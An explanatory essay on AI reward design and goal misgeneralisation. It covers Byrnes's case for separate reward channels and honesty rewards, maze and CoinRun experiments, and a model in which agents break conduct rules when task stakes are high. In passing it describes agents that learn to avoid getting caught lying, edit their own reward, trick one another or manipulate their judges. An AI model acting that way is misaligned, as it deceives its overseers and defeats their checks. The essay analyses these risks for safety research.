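In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes argues that some parts of a brain need different rewards, using the example of a young bird learning to sing. Let q be the quality of its song, from 0 to 1. The part that controls singing should get more reward for a better song, so its reward could be q. But the part that chooses between practising and looking for food should get more reward for practising when the song is bad, because a bad singer needs more practice. Its reward for practising could be 1 − q. If the brain added the two rewards and sent the total to every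 part, each would receive q + (1 − q) = 1, however well the bird sang.

Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem, since a bird that improved slowly would find practice dull and might stop. The solution is to send each signal only to the part of the learner that needs it, as Byrnes says happens in birds. In recordings, dopamine neurons in songbirds respond to how close each note comes to the song the bird is copying, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. That fits a signal for the singing itself, but doesn't test whether another signal rewards practice.

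Byrnes also argues that some parts of the brain should not learn from reward. Suppose a spider frightened a camper, and the camper's whole brain then changed to make such frights less likely. The camper might avoid that campsite, but might also learn to shut their eyes at a scuttling noise, or stop recognising spiders. Perception should therefore learn mostly by prediction. The game score did shape UNREAL's vision, apparently without causing this problem, probably because the game calculates the score, so failing to see an enemy doesn't protect the score. The danger is greater when a reward depends on the learner's own perception, as fear does.

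Byrnes suggests that the part of an AI system that talks to people should get a reward for honesty that doesn't depend on how well the rest of the system does its job. An AI that badly wants to invent a better solar panel would then have less reason to mislead people about its plans. Byrnes has no detailed design, and warns that parts with different rewards might try to trick each other.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes urges researchers to find out which rewards, if any, would produce agents that are not ruthless. Almost all current rewards depend only on visible behaviour, so a penalty for lying in practice penalises getting caught. Human social drives seem to depend on thoughts as well. For example, people can feel proud just by imagining that a friend approves of them. An AI designer could imitate this only by reading some of the agent's thoughts and making its reward depend on them.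 Byrnes proposes this as a research direction and does not provide a finished reward function.

There are good reasons for doubt. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but says its details are far from validated. A large share of the cell types in a mouse's brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits an elaborate innate teacher but isn't specific evidence for Thought Assessors. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* also argues that AI safety should learn from neuroscience, but says neuroscience has poorly described how we balance competing rewards.

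The theory may also have little to do with the AI systems people use. Byrnes expects the most capable future systems to be brain-like agents that never stop learning. Today's leading systems are language models, which get most of their knowledge from predicting text and have no innate steering subsystem. The Asterisk essay concedes that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if language models turn out to be enough. Byrnes thinks the warning about visible behaviour would still apply to language models that got most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

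### One reward, two wrong goals

Even a well-designed reward doesn't determine what the trained agent will pursue. In the CoinRun experiment, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues later found several other ways a correct reward can produce a wrong goal.

In one experiment, an agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest required a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent spent extra time collecting all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. It had come to treat keys as an objective, although picking one up had never earned it a reward.

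In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" would have earned full reward in training, so the reward did not favour the goal the designer intended.

The team also found that the CoinRun agent's critic gave much higher value estimates at the end of a level, and that whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials. A single reward for coins had produced two different wrong goals, because the critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to go right. An actor can therefore learn the wrong goal even with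 a perfect critic, and giving each reward its own critic doesn't remove that risk.

Byrnes finds a similar gap in people. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people already addicted take medicines that make the drug less rewarding. We usually approve of both choices, but an agent that avoided or edited its reward might alarm a programmer.

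### Why more channels may not mean more goals

Suppose an agent has two reward channels, and in training the intended goal for each always coincides with something else, as the coin did with the end of the level. The agent could learn either the intended goal or the lookalike for each channel, so four combinations of goals would earn the same rewards in training. With ten such channels there would be 1,024 combinations, and only one would consist entirely of intended goals.

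Training has to include situations in which goals that look alike call for different behavior, and a little variety may not be enough. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, Langosco's agent learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent relied less on location as the region grew, but it didn't stop relying on it until the region was quite large.

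Training on different reward channels can also produce a single goal. If running right earns the coin, saves time and avoids enemies, an agent rewarded for all three might learn only to run right. An easy reward can crowd out a harder one, as brevity crowded out correctness in the mathematics experiments.

There is little direct evidence on whether separate channels give agents more robust goals. Langosco and colleagues used a single reward in each experiment. Dulberg's group found that a modular agent did better than a standard one in an unfamiliar situation, but they measured how well the agents kept their internal levels steady, not whether they had learned the right goal. The two agents also had slightly different rewards. A better test would train two matched agents on the same rewards, giving one the total and the other separate channels, and then move the coin.

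### Rules that later training can undo

An agent that has learned the right balance between its goals may later lose it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study this in *Alignment by Socialization* with a mathematical model of agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct.

Many copies of an agent face the same choice. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that chose it survive to be copied again. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, each copy has the best chance of survival if it always chooses the task. But if they all do so, the first exception wipes them out. When a fraction f of the copies choose the task, the population's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

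0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.8, so the best strategy matches how often the environment rewards each action. If people never reward the task, the best f is 0.

An agent that gives fixed weights to the task and the rule can't match every situation. In Brennan and colleagues' illustration, the best fixed weights make the agent choose the task with probability

σ(2.18 × task stakes − 2.98 × conduct stakes)

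where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When the conduct stakes are 2.5, people in this illustration never reward the task. The agent still breaks the rule 29 per cent of the time if the task stakes are 3, and 99.6 per cent of the time if they are 6. A valuable enough task always outbids the rule.

The alternative is to learn from experience in each situation separately:

probability of choosing the task = (1 + times the task was rewarded) / (2 + times the situation arose)

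After 100 encounters in which people reward only good conduct, a process Brennan and colleagues call *socialization*, the agent breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time, whatever the task is worth. If it then moves to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, it takes another 100 encounters before it breaks the rule half the time, but only 12 before it is more likely than not to have broken it at least once. After 1,000 encounters with people, the figures are 1,000 and 37, so longer socialization delays the first violation much less than it delays frequent violations.

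An agent that forgets earlier training is more vulnerable. If each new outcome moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest lesson, its behaviour reverses within seven encounters, no matter how long people have trained it.

The team also trained small neural networks in the same environment, then raised the task stakes to twice the highest value used in training. Networks that had learned to predict which action people would reward broke the rule in 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Networks that had learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions never broke the rule within the training range, but broke it in 69 or 83 per cent of cases at the higher stakes, depending on whether they had replayed old experience. This looks much like goal misgeneralisation. One of the predicting networks did worse when given an extra input that marked the forbidden situations, breaking the rule in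 43 per cent of cases.

Memory mattered most when the rewards changed. A predicting network that replayed its whole history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time after about 21 encounters with each situation in the task-only environment. Predicting networks without replay broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four encounters.

These results favour learned trade-offs over fixed weights, but not several rewards over one. Brennan and colleagues point out that their learned policy could run on a single score for each action, and that its advantage doesn't come from keeping the two objectives apart. They also assume that agents can't manipulate whoever judges them. An agent socialized by a bad environment would learn bad conduct just as faithfully. They propose repeating the experiment on an open-weight language model, raising the value of a task while keeping the rule the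 same, but have not yet done so.
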